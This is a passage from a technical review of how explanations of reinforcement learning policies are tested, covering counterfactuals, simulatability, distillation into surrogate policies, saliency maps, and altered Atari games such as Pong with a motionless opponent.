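Most of these tests use games or small grids. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) instead uses a simulated bike-sharing system modelled on New York's. The state has 38 features, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each of five stations. The agent chooses where to take bikes from, where to send them, and how many to move.

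One study compared GANterfactual-RL, adapted to named features, with three versions of RACCER. One version uses the original tree search. The other two, Advance and Rewind, use an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects sequences of actions. Advance searches future actions, while Rewind looks for different past actions that would have led to a different decision now.

| Method | Time per counterfactual | Features changed | Plausible |
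|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | under 0.001 s | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER, tree search | 191 s | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 s | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 s | 59% | 100% |

Once trained, GANterfactual-RL generates states almost instantly, but training took about 14 hours. Some of its states broke basic rules, for example by putting more bikes at a station than it could hold. The RACCER methods avoid this because they take their states from the simulator, but they need to be able to reset it to any state. Gajcin and colleagues had to add this feature to the original software.

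All four methods found a counterfactual for 99% of the 100 states tested, but the target was easy. Because there were so many possible actions, any change of action counted, such as moving nine bikes instead of ten. The counterfactuals were also far from minimal. Even the tree search changed about 12 of the 38 features on average, and GANterfactual-RL changed about 26. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on users, who would have to work out which of those changes altered the agent's action.

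## Whether a reader can predict the policy's actions

Simulatability is how well a person can predict what a policy will do. Testers can measure it directly by showing people a state, asking which action the policy will take, and comparing their answers with the action it takes.

### Following one decision and reading the whole policy

Kohler and colleagues take the idea of simulatability from Zachary Lipton's 2018 essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which distinguishes two senses of the term. One is how hard it is for a person to reproduce the computation that leads from a state to an action, and the other is how hard it is to read through the whole policy.

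A large decision tree can be easy to follow for a single decision but hard to understand as a whole. In a balanced tree with 128 leaves, each decision takes seven comparisons, but a person who wants to know everything the tree might do has to read 127 comparisons and 128 actions. A small neural network uses all of its parameters for every decision because it has no branches to skip, but there may be fewer of them to read. Lipton therefore argued that a compact network can be easier to grasp than a very deep tree.

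Kohler and colleagues' linear policy for MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, is short enough to follow by hand. From the position $x$ and velocity $v$, it computes one sum per action:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{accelerate left:}\quad & 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575 \\ \text{coast:}\quad & -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.630 \\ \text{accelerate right:}\quad & -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054 \end{aligned}$$

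At position −0.5 and velocity 0.02, the sums are about −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the car accelerates right. Calculating this action takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions, and two comparisons.

A reader who studies the whole policy can notice that the car usually accelerates in the direction it is already moving, and can then predict most actions without arithmetic. At position −0.5, the car accelerates left if its velocity is below about −0.009, accelerates right if it is between about −0.009 and 0.067, and coasts above that. Velocities run from −0.07 to 0.07, so this rule predicts the action correctly for about 92% of them at this position.

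To turn simulatability into a score, let $h(s,e)$ be the action that a reader predicts in state $s$ with the help of an explanation $e$. The score is the share of correct predictions:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(e) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\mathbf{1}\{h(s,e) = \pi(s)\}\right].$$

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same measure for text classifiers. Readers first learn about the task, then see examples of the classifier's outputs, and finally predict its outputs for new texts. They may see explanations in the first two phases but not in the last, because an explanation of a particular output can reveal that output. The explanations' contribution is the score of readers who saw them minus the score of readers who saw none.

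When a policy is readable, such as a decision tree, people can look at it while they predict its actions. The test then measures how well they can read the policy rather than what they have learned about it.

### Copying a policy into a simpler one

Nobody can follow the computation of a large neural network by hand, so researchers often train a surrogate policy to copy it, a process called distillation. Kohler and colleagues use the following procedure:

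1. Run the network, and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Train the simple model to predict those actions.
3. Run the simple model, and record the states that it visits, along with the action the network would have taken in each.
4. Add these examples to the data, train the simple model again, and repeat from step 3.

Stopping after step 2 is called behaviour cloning, and the full loop is called DAgger. The extra steps help because the copy's mistakes can lead it into states that the network never visits, where behaviour cloning provides no examples of what to do. DAgger produced better copies in both groups of tasks where Kohler and colleagues compared the two.

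A variant called Q-DAgger also gives each state a weight, $w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, which is the largest loss in expected return that a wrong action could cause. If the network's action is worth 10 and the worst alternative is worth 9.5, the weight is 0.5. If the worst alternative is worth 2, the weight is 8, so training puts more emphasis on making the copy match the network in that state.

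Researchers measure a surrogate's fidelity in two ways. Action fidelity is the share of states in which the surrogate takes the same action as the original, or the average squared difference if actions are continuous. Return fidelity is the surrogate's return divided by the original's. Qian and colleagues found that the two can disagree when they copied a LunarLander agent:

| Surrogate | Same action as the agent | Share of the agent's return |
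|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The tree matched more of the agent's actions than the logistic regression did, but it achieved less than half of the agent's return, while the logistic regression achieved almost twice that return. A low original return can easily inflate ratios like these, and this agent was one of the weaker ones. For a stronger agent in the same task, the tree achieved 81.8% of the agent's return and the logistic regression 99.1%.

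One reason for the disagreement is that some mistakes do far more harm than others. Another is that mistakes add up over an episode. If a surrogate matches 99% of actions and its mismatches are independent, it has only about a 13% chance of completing 200 steps without a mismatch. After a mismatch, it may be in a state for which it had little training data. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found that a smaller error in the actions did not always bring a higher return, which they attribute to small deviations that accumulate.

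Qian and colleagues treat return as the more important measure, which is reasonable if the surrogate will replace the network. Action fidelity matters more if the surrogate is meant to explain the network. The logistic regression's high return does not make it a good description of the agent, because their actions differ in 27% of states.

Action fidelity also depends on which states the tester uses. If every sign on the car's road is red, a surrogate that treats all signs as red has perfect action fidelity, even though it would be wrong at blue signs. Qian and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man agent always took the same action, so its surrogate, a tree with a single leaf, had perfect fidelity.

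A reader who understands a surrogate may still mispredict the network's actions. If readers correctly predict the surrogate's action in a share $p$ of states, and the surrogate matches the network in a share $f$ of the same states, then their predictions are right about the network in at least $p + f - 1$ of them. With $p = 0.90$ and $f = 0.78$, this lower bound is 68%.

### About 40,000 distilled policies

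Studies with people are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for stand-ins that a computer can measure. They distilled about 40,000 policies: 35,000 for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots, and 400 for Atari games described by lists of objects. The policies were of 15 kinds:

- linear policies
- decision trees of five sizes, which compare one feature with a threshold at each branch
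- oblique decision trees of five sizes, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold
- small neural networks of four sizes

The time a processor takes to compute an action was the stand-in for following one decision, and the policy's size in bytes was the stand-in for reading the whole policy.

Both figures depend heavily on software. A library may run a network as a few fast operations on whole arrays of numbers but work through a tree one branch at a time. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfolded" each policy, rewriting it as a plain Python program that performs every operation in sequence. Without unfolding, policies of the same kind scored nearly the same even when one had many more parameters than another, which contradicts earlier evidence that a tree's size affects how interpretable people find it.

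After unfolding, trees were faster than networks in the simple control tasks. But networks could take up fewer bytes than trees with a similar number of parameters, so their ranking depended on the measure.

Kohler and colleagues found that the best compromise between return and simplicity was a network in LunarLander and a tree in Pong, whichever measure they used. Policies for LunarLander could become simpler up to a point without losing return, while only policies that were simple enough solved Pong. The researchers suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise, as it does for other models.

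Some fairly simple policies solved Pong, which has 20 features per state, and the robot task HalfCheetah, which has 17. None solved Seaquest, which has 180. This fits the view that simple policies are hard to find when states have many features, but the search also covered far fewer policies for the Atari games, about 400 of the 40,000.

Finally, Kohler and colleagues measured how long it takes to prove something about a policy. For example, a query might be whether LunarLander has any state close to the ground in which the policy would push the lander downwards. A program called a solver returns "SAT" if such a state exists and "UNSAT" if it has ruled out every state in that range. They generated 500 random queries per task and reported the times for the "UNSAT" results.

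Verification time rose exponentially as networks became slower or larger, which agrees with the complexity results of Barceló and colleagues. However, Kohler and colleagues compared only networks. They left out trees because trees need a different solver, whose times would not be comparable. The queries were also random ranges of states and actions, not questions that someone had a reason to ask.

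### Does processor time measure human effort?

Kohler and colleagues argue that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies, but the evidence for this is weak. Nobody in their experiment read the unfolded programs. The user studies they cite found trees easier to understand than models built on equations, which agrees with their results for processor time. Their results for size disagree with those studies but agree with Lipton's argument about compact networks. Since the literature supported both outcomes, almost any result would have looked like confirmation.

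What is hard for a processor also differs from what is hard for a person. A processor multiplies 30.830 by 0.02 about as easily as it checks which of two numbers is larger, but most people find the multiplication much harder. People also lose their place and forget intermediate results.

Size in bytes has similar problems. Replacing "s[1]" with "velocity" makes a program longer but easier to read. Neither measure reflects shortcuts such as "push the way the car is already moving", which can save a reader nearly all the work.

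The proxy measures are more convincing when comparing policies of the same kind. A decision tree with 8 leaves takes less work to read than one with 128, for both a person and a processor. Comparing a tree with a neural network still requires asking people to predict each policy's actions and recording their accuracy and time.

### Predicting Mountain Car from a graph

Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*. Their method, CAPS, summarises a policy as a graph. It records at most 500 steps of the agent's behaviour and groups similar states into clusters, which become the nodes. Arrows between the nodes show which action the agent takes, where it leads and how often.

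A graph with more nodes is more accurate but harder to read. To choose the number, CAPS minimises

$$\text{value error} + \text{action entropy} + \lambda \times \text{number of nodes}.$$

The value error measures how badly the graph predicts the value of each cluster from the clusters that follow it. The action entropy is low when the agent nearly always takes the same action within a cluster, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for size. CAPS then labels each node by combining short phrases that users wrote, such as "high up on the left slope" and "moving left slowly".

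Liu and colleagues showed each of 163 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers one of three frames from Mountain Car and asked them to predict the agent's next action. Most workers also got a graph, either from CAPS or from one of two earlier methods. Before predicting the action, these workers had to find the node that matched the frame, and Liu and colleagues then told them the correct node.

| Graph | People | Right node | Right action | Both right |
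|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Earlier method, no labels | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Earlier method, with pictures | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract gives 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method. The detailed results do not support those figures. They show 70% and 16% for getting both answers right, which is still a large advantage for CAPS.

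The 3% is far below the 33% that random guessing among three actions would give. Most people probably expected the car to accelerate towards the goal on the right, but a trained agent first has to build up momentum. General knowledge therefore led to worse predictions than guessing on these frames, and the CAPS group's success must have come from the graph.

However, Liu and colleagues picked the three frames by hand from a single episode, so the 87% may not hold for the rest of the policy. Neither of the earlier graphs had labels in words, so the study does not show how much of the benefit came from the labels and how much from the clusters. Adding words to the earlier graphs might shrink the gap considerably.

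The question about the action was also fairly easy once people knew the node, because they only had to read the arrows. Of the ten people in the CAPS group who chose the wrong node, eight still gave the right action after learning the correct node. The 70% figure is more relevant for someone using a graph on their own.

The graph is only a summary of the policy, so Liu and colleagues checked its action fidelity over about 2,000 steps in each of five tasks. CAPS matched or beat the two earlier methods in four of them. The exception was a small grid task where one of the earlier methods could nearly memorise the agent's actions.

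In a second study, about 50 students used an interactive version of the graph. When asked what the agent would do at a particular node, 96% answered correctly in a grid task and 98% in Mountain Car. The study had no comparison group without the graph, so these figures mainly show that the students could read the graph.

### Tracing a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man

Qian and colleagues ran a similar test with 50 participants and a decision tree distilled from a Ms. Pac-Man agent. In each of four questions, participants received some feature values and had to work out the tree's action. The researchers recorded the answers and response times, and asked participants how much they trusted the tree.

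In an example from the paper, three threshold comparisons lead to a leaf for action 7. Feature 13 is 6.81 (above 0.81), feature 7 is 0 (below 1.97), and feature 11 is 11.71 (below 20.08). The agent took action 7 in 99.7% of the 76,141 recorded states that reached this leaf.

A reader can follow the steps easily but learns little about the game from them, because nobody knows what feature 13 stands for. To predict the next move with the tree, a person watching Ms. Pac-Man would need someone else to run the network that computes the features and read out the values.

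The test itself also has problems. The four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, but the printed tree first checks whether feature 13 is above 0.81. Participants could not have taken the first step from those values, so the questions may belong to a different version of the tree. The printed tree is also cut off after three levels, but the tree that nearly matched the agent's return was the full one. Qian and colleagues present the answers only as charts and do not state an overall accuracy. The study is therefore poor evidence that people can predict the agent's actions.

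Their tree for LunarLander would make a better test because its features have physical meanings. One path leads to firing the main engine when the vertical velocity is at most −0.1 and the angular velocity is at most 0.02. A reader can see that this slows a falling lander and could make a reasonable prediction from watching the screen.

### Language models as judges

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used language models in place of human judges to assess the rule lists that ORCAID produces. For Mountain Car with continuous actions, ORCAID needed only two rules to perform as well as the original network. Depending on the region of the state, the acceleration is set to either $0.8x + 0.4$ or $0.6x - 0.5v - 0.9$. The researchers calculate the size of this rule list as 16, by adding the 5 numbers in the conditions, the 6 uses of conditions in the rules and the 5 numbers in the formulas.

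Six language models compared ORCAID's rules with decision trees in nine control tasks, and then with the rules of an older program called Cubist. They were given a description of the task and the two surrogates, labelled Model A and Model B. They scored each surrogate from 1 to 5 on 15 questions and chose an overall winner. For human comprehensibility, for example, a 5 meant that a user could trace a decision through a few intuitive steps, and a 1 meant that the user would have to memorise many unintuitive steps.

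ORCAID's average scores ranged from 2.6 to 4.5 across the tasks, and the trees' scores ranged from 1.6 to 3.0. All six judges preferred ORCAID to the trees in seven tasks. In the other two, they split evenly but gave the trees slightly higher scores. All six preferred ORCAID to Cubist in eight tasks, and the two tied in the ninth.

It is unclear how well these scores measure simulatability. The judges assessed whether a user could trace a decision, but nobody asked them to predict the policy's action in a given state. That test would have been easy to run, and each answer would have been either right or wrong.

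The average also counts some qualities more than once. The scoring guides for three of the 15 questions (granularity, minimal granularity and global interpretability) all reward a sensible number or size of regions. ORCAID merges regions to keep its lists short, so it benefits on all three.

The scores also seem to depend on the competing method. In one task, ORCAID averaged 2.6 when judged alongside a tree and 3.5 alongside Cubist. If the judges saw the same ORCAID rules both times, the scores are informative only as comparisons within each pair. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave it to future work to check whether people agree with the judges.

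### Language models as predictors

Language models can also take the reader's place in a prediction test. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues used this approach in *ConSim* to compare explanations of text classifiers under 24,560 settings. This cost about seven dollars with the small model GPT-4o-mini making the predictions, while a study of that size with people would not be feasible.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated and extended these experiments and found a serious problem. Language models could often predict a classifier's output without any explanation, or even examples of its behaviour. Given only the task and the class names, they scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

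A score of 0.7 is higher than it sounds because the researchers chose test texts so that the classifier was right on only half of them. A language model that always gave the correct class would score 0.5. To reach 0.7, it also had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts misled both.

Adding explanations usually improved the scores only slightly, and with one of the four language models it did not help. Even an obviously bad explanation could score as well as a good one. When the classifier had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another used "Dentistry" and "teeth", but both methods averaged 0.712.

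*ConSim* had tried to prevent such shortcuts by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1". Poché and colleagues showed that this creates a different shortcut. They added a fake explanation that named the predicted class, such as "surgeon" for "Class_0". It contained no information about how the classifier works, but it revealed what the label meant and beat every real method.

Poché and colleagues found clearer gains from explanations on a dataset of similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the correct class is harder to guess, and they do not conclude that language models ignore explanations. They tested only models with up to 15 billion parameters and without step-by-step reasoning, so larger models might make better use of explanations.

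The same shortcut is possible with policies. Someone who knows how to drive could predict that the car with the roadside sign brakes when the obstacle is close for its speed, without learning anything about this particular car. If they also assume that it treats red signs like blue ones, they will be right in 33 of its 36 states, or 92%, and wrong only in the three where the red sign makes it brake.

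Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's mistakes in the test. For a policy, this means including more states where it does something a sensible player would not. If half of the test states came from the three where the red sign matters, the driver's score would fall from 92% to 50%. Liu and colleagues' Mountain Car frames had a similar effect, since people without a graph did badly on them. Whichever states are used, the test needs a group without explanations, because otherwise nobody can tell how much of a high score comes from prior knowledge.

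### Predicting the action after a change

In a counterfactual prediction test, the reader first sees what the policy did and then predicts what it would do after a specific change. *ConSim* distinguishes counterfactual simulatability, which measures how well understanding carries over to cases close to one decision, from the ordinary simulatability it tests, which measures understanding over all inputs.

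For the car, a tester could show that it braked at distance 3 and speed 1 with a red sign, give the explanation "the obstacle was close", and ask what the car would have done with a blue sign. A reader who believes this explanation will wrongly answer that the car would still have braked. A reader given the explanation "the sign was red and the obstacle was three units away" can answer correctly. An ordinary test with random states would rarely include a question for which the two explanations lead to different answers.

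Existing tests of policies come close to this but do not quite do it. In Gajcin and Dusparic's study, people saw counterfactuals and then predicted the agent's actions in new states. Liu and colleagues let students ask up to three "what if" questions, but the tool answered them by showing the relevant graph. The students were then asked whether the behaviour was optimal. Self-reported confidence in understanding the agent rose for 21 of 44 students in Mountain Car and fell for 8, and in the grid task it rose for 15 of 51 and fell for 10. The study had no comparison group that went without the questions.

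All of this evidence about predicting policies comes from games and control tasks, and the evidence about language models as predictors comes from text classifiers. Qian and colleagues propose extending their method to language models trained with reinforcement learning, treating the user's prompt as the observation and the output tokens (words or parts of words) as the actions. Exact matches would be a poor measure there, because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. A tester would probably have to ask readers to predict some property of the whole answer, such as whether the model will refuse a request.

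## Using the criteria together with saliency maps

A saliency map can suggest which feature a policy uses, but a tester still has to check whether it does. Starting with the map makes sense because it takes little work and shortens the list of features to test. The tester then changes the marked feature in a few states, works out which states the result holds in, and checks whether a person who knows the result can predict the policy's actions.

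| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | The policy, one of its outputs and some states | A ranking of features, from which the tester writes a claim about one feature and the action | Nothing yet, but a map that hardly depends on the trained weights is no basis for a claim |
| Single-feature intervention | The claim, some states with only that feature changed, and the predicted action in each | The states in which the action changed, and the direction of the change | The action stays the same where the claim predicts a change, or changes the other way |
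| Consistency check | Many pairs of states that differ only in that feature | The range of states in which the feature matters | The action changes outside the claimed range, or stays the same inside it |
| Prediction test | An explanation based on these results, people who read it and people who do not | The difference in accuracy between the two groups | Readers predict no better than the other group |

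The tester should write the claim down before changing anything, for example in the fixed form that Atrey and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, almost any response from the policy can seem to confirm it. If readers fail the prediction test, the claim may still be true, but they have not learned it from the explanation.

### The procedure on the car

The car brakes when $2v + [c = \text{red}] - d + 0.5 > 0$. The gradient of this score is the same in all 36 states:

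| Feature | Size of gradient | Range | Gradient × range | States in which it can flip the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Speed | 2 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The raw gradients rank speed first, with distance and colour tied. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's range gives the most the feature can change the score, and these products rank the features in the same order as their flip shares. The proportions also match here, because 30, 24 and 6 are in the ratio 5 to 4 to 1. In a weighted sum, a feature that can change the score more can usually move it across zero from more states.

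But the exact match is a coincidence of the numbers in this rule. If the constant were 5.5 instead of 0.5, the car would brake in all 36 states and no feature could change its action, but the gradients would be the same, with or without scaling.

The scaled gradients also cannot show where a feature matters. Colour determines the action only at $(d, v) = (1,0)$, $(3,1)$ and $(5,2)$, but its gradient is the same there as everywhere else.

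Suppose the tester uses the map to claim that a red sign can make the car brake where a blue one would not. At distance 3 and speed 1, changing the sign from blue to red makes the car brake, as predicted. At distance 5 and speed 0, the same change has no effect, so a tester who tried only this state might reject a true claim. Even a test of ten randomly chosen states would miss the effect about 16% of the time, since $(5/6)^{10} \approx 0.16$.

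The map can help here if the tester also knows the score. Changing the colour moves the score by 1, so it can flip the action only where the score is within 1 of zero. This leaves 11 states to test, including all 6 in which colour matters.

The consistency check shows that colour does not matter at every speed when the obstacle is three units away, as the tester could wrongly conclude from the success at distance 3 and speed 1. At that distance, the car always drives on at speed 0 and always brakes at speed 2, whatever the colour. The action changes in 3 of the 18 pairs of states that differ only in colour, so the tester can correct the claim to say that colour matters only when the distance is one more than twice the speed.

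The share of pairs in which the action changes, 3 out of 18, is an example of what *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) calls a behaviour measure. This is any function $m$ that gives each policy $\pi$ a number $m(\pi)$, with higher numbers for policies that show the behaviour more strongly. The paper's examples average some function of the policy's output over a set of observations that is the same for every policy. The tester can score a retrained car in the same way, using the same 18 pairs, without running it on the road. If the share falls to zero, the fault is gone from those states. But the measure is based only on actions, so it does not show whether the unnecessary braking causes accidents.

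"Colour matters a little" is too vague to help a reader in the prediction test. A reader who learns that red signs make the car brake earlier knows the direction of the effect, but may wrongly expect a red sign to make the car brake at distance 5 and speed 0. The car's whole rule also fits in one sentence. The car brakes if the distance is at most twice the speed, or at most one unit more than that if the sign is red. Someone who has learned this rule can predict the action in all 36 states. The test has to include the three states in which a red sign changes the action.

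### When the map and the intervention disagree

If a saliency map marks a feature and changing that feature changes the action, this supports the claim that the policy uses the feature in the states tested. However, the agreement is weak evidence if the map and the test rely on the same change, such as blacking out an object, because the network may be reacting to the black patch. Moving the object within the game is a more independent test.

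A feature can also be salient even when changing it doesn't change the action. The most common reason is probably that the score changes without crossing the threshold, as when the sign turns red at distance 5 and speed 0. The map may also explain an output that has little to do with the choice of action, such as the value of the state. Measuring the change in the action probabilities and trying larger changes to the feature can help identify the cause.

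Redundant features can produce the same result. Suppose a car has two obstacle sensors, with readings $x_1$ and $x_2$ that are 1 if the sensor detects an obstacle and 0 if it does not. The car brakes when the score $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$ is above 0. If both sensors detect an obstacle, the gradient of the score with respect to each reading is 1. Switching off either sensor lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.5, so the car still brakes. It drives on only if both are switched off.

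A saliency map can also fail to mark a feature that does change the action. One possible cause is saturation, where small changes to the input no longer affect the score. Let $z$ be the original car's braking score, and suppose a network instead computes $\min(z, 1)$ and brakes if the result is above zero. The network takes the same action as the original rule in every state. At distance 0 and speed 2 with a blue sign, $z$ is 4.5, so the network's score is 1 and all its gradients are zero. A gradient map would mark nothing, but moving the obstacle to distance 5 would make the car drive on.

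Two policies that always choose the same action can have different gradient maps, but any input change that flips one policy's action must also flip the other's. Integrated gradients partly avoids saturation because the path it follows from a baseline to the input includes parts where the score still changes.

A feature unmarked by the saliency map can also seem to matter because the intervention changed something else. In Pong, for example, when the tester moves the ball, the opponent's paddle follows it.

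A feature may still matter in combination with another even if the map doesn't mark it and intervening on it changes nothing. Suppose the car with two sensors brakes when $\max(x_1, x_2) - 0.5 > 0$. When both sensors detect the obstacle, switching off either one leaves the score at 0.5. A perturbation map would therefore give both sensors zero saliency, and neither single intervention would change the action, although the car is braking only because of its sensors. Testers should therefore change features together if they carry the same information. Beylier and colleagues' simulated arm had such an overlap, since it could find the buttons by sensing its joints as well as by vision as long as they stayed in fixed places.

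### The Pong agents and the opponent's paddle

The best-known case of a misleading saliency map in reinforcement learning comes from Delfosse and colleagues, whose Pong agents relied on the opponent's paddle. The researchers trained some agents on screen images and others on named features. Over three training runs each, the image-trained agents averaged 16.4 points and the feature-trained agents averaged 17.2, out of a maximum of 21.

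Saliency maps for image-based agents marked all three moving objects: the agent's own paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle. This looked sensible, since a good player would follow the ball and aim it past the opponent.

Delfosse and colleagues found the problem by examining the agents with named features, which they had converted into decision trees. In one state, they followed the tree's path to the chosen action and found that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and hardly at all on the ball. They then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a short delay. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the positions every ten frames, and measured a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. They suggest that the opponent's paddle may even have been a more reliable guide than the ball,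 because the ball flickers on the screen.

The tree described only the agent it came from. For the image-based agents, it supplied a hypothesis, which the researchers tested by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both kinds of agent then performed at about the level of random play.

The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle, but it was a mistake to assume that the agent used it for aiming. An agent that infers the ball's height from the opponent's paddle could have the same three bright objects on its map if, for example, it uses the ball's horizontal position for timing.

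To correct the fault, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent and other information they considered unnecessary, such as colours, from the named features and trained new agents. These averaged 17.5 points, so an agent does not need the opponent's position to play well. They also played well against the invisible opponent, but this was inevitable because they had never received its position. In another experiment, the researchers gave agents an extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball, and these agents did not rely on the opponent either.

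Blüml and colleagues later tested more agents on a version of Pong in which the opponent stays visible but stands still while the ball approaches the agent. Atari's source code is not public, so they changed the game's memory as it ran. They found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed, and whenever it showed the ball moving towards the agent, they overwrote the opponent's vertical position with its previous value.

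| Player | Normal Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

For five of the six algorithms, the agents' scores fell by at least 18 points. The scores of IMPALA's agents fell by only 3, which is within the uncertainty of the scores, so it would be wrong to say that all Pong agents depend on the opponent. The form of the input also seems to matter. PPO agents that received only masks of the objects, instead of the full screen, fell from 19 to 12. But these agents had trained for 40 million frames instead of 200 million, so the masks may not be the only reason for the smaller drop.

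The human scores are weak evidence that the altered game is easier, because the players were beginners and the margins of error overlap. The change only restricts the opponent's movement, which is a better reason to think the game is no harder.

Blüml and colleagues' tests on other games show why each result needs careful interpretation. In Breakout, PPO agents scored 391 in the original game and 413 after the researchers coloured all the bricks red. When they instead coloured the paddle and ball red, the agents' score fell to 4, while people's scores rose slightly. A tester who had recoloured only the bricks could have concluded that colour does not matter to these agents.

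In Kangaroo, the player has to climb to a captive baby kangaroo while monkeys attack. Without the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, the PPO agents' score fell from 13,525 to 0, while people's scores rose from about 460 to 2,431. Delfosse and colleagues had found that agents in this game tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys for points. Removing the monkeys was therefore bound to lower the agents' score, but people could still earn plenty of points, so the agents had apparently not learned to climb to the baby.

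Altered games are becoming a common test. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on 13 original Atari games and evaluates them on altered versions. *JAXtari* (2026), a faster and easily modified collection of Atari games, includes a Pong opponent that moves at random. Random movement should break the link between opponent and ball more thoroughly than an opponent that stops only when the ball approaches the agent. But Blüml and colleagues warn that developers may start to fit their agents to the published variants, which would then reveal less about how the agents choose actions.

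### Cost and access

The tests differ a great deal in how much work they take and in what the tester needs to have access to:

| Test | Access needed | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | The network's weights | One pass backwards through the network per state |
| Perturbation map | The network's scores for altered inputs | One run per patch, or 256 per frame with the settings of Greydanus and colleagues |
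| Single-feature intervention | The policy's actions and control over the state | One run per altered state |
| Consistency check | The same, plus a definition of similar states | At most two runs per pair |
| Altered game | A simulator that the tester can change | Whole episodes, such as 30 per version of a game |
| Prediction test | An explanation and a group of people | Dozens of participants, or more than 100 |

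Interventions and consistency checks can use the same runs of the policy. For the car, running the policy once in each of the 36 states is enough to test every feature change and compare every pair of states. For larger tasks, using a fixed set of observations reduces computation and, as Rachum and colleagues point out, avoids random variation between episodes.

Preparing a test can take longer than running it. Beylier and colleagues computed their object scores from just 50 inputs, but they had to label the objects in each one and make sure that every object was present and none overlapped. To alter a game through its memory, someone first has to find out what the relevant memory cells do.

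Playing whole episodes takes more computation. Blüml and colleagues ran about 1,500 episodes per agent, or 18,000 in total. They do not consider a single episode computationally demanding, but training their own PPO agents took 500 to 700 hours on graphics processors. Their study of human players also paid each of its 160 participants £7 plus a bonus of up to £3, so total payments were between £1,120 and £1,600. A prediction test with as many participants would probably cost a similar amount if its sessions also lasted 45 to 50 minutes.

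Lack of access can rule out a test. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), most interpretability methods need a model's weights and internal activations, which the owners of the most powerful models often keep private. The behavioural tests need only the policy's actions in states the tester chooses, so an outside tester may be able to use them when a gradient map is impossible.

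### Better decisions or a true account of the policy

Researchers also disagree about what makes an explanation good. Orgad and colleagues argue that the field should judge interpretability work by whether it leads to useful decisions outside interpretability research. They call a work actionable if its findings lead people to do something they would not otherwise have done. They assess actionability by how precisely the work specifies the action and how well the evidence shows that the action works. In one of their examples, researchers traced a robot's behaviour to individual training demonstrations, discarded the harmful ones, and achieved the best results to date with 33% of the original data.

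Their main reason is that interpretability lacks a clear signal of success, such as the benchmarks in other areas of machine learning. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who considered the work insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues add that a successful application is evidence that a finding is real and not an artefact of the analysis. They do not require exploratory research to be immediately useful, but they want comparisons with simpler methods. They cite a benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

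The argument for judging explanations by how accurately they describe the policy is that their usefulness depends on the audience. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* criticises user studies because their results vary between groups of users. It proposes measures that do not depend on users, such as how well a set of extracted rules matches the agent's behaviour. It presents these measures as an addition to human judgements, so it does not reject usefulness as a criterion.

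A false explanation can lead to a good decision. Suppose an engineer believes the car brakes early because red signs make the obstacle look closer to its camera. The engineer replaces the red signs with blue ones, and the early braking stops. But the explanation is wrong. The car receives the correct distance, and it brakes early because its rule adds 1 to the score for a red sign. If the engineer later installs a better camera and goes back to red signs, the car will brake early again.

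Conversely, a true explanation may not improve any decision. If the engineer always randomises the signs' colours when training cars, and this removes the fault, nobody needs to know the three situations in which colour used to matter. An analysis that found those situations would not be actionable by Orgad and colleagues' definition, even if it were entirely correct.

Truth should come first, because people often use an explanation for decisions its authors did not foresee. Usefulness is then a good way to choose between explanations that have passed the tests. Rachum and colleagues suggest comparing types of explanation through user studies with objective measures of success. A prediction test is one such study, and it also checks explanations for truth, since the policy's actions determine which answers are correct.

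A successful repair is weaker evidence for an explanation if a rival explanation would have led to the same result. For example, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent's paddle from the input, and the new agents played well. We would expect this if the old agents had relied on the paddle, but also if they had followed the ball all along and failed against the invisible opponent only because the screen looked unfamiliar. The version with the visible, motionless opponent is better evidence.
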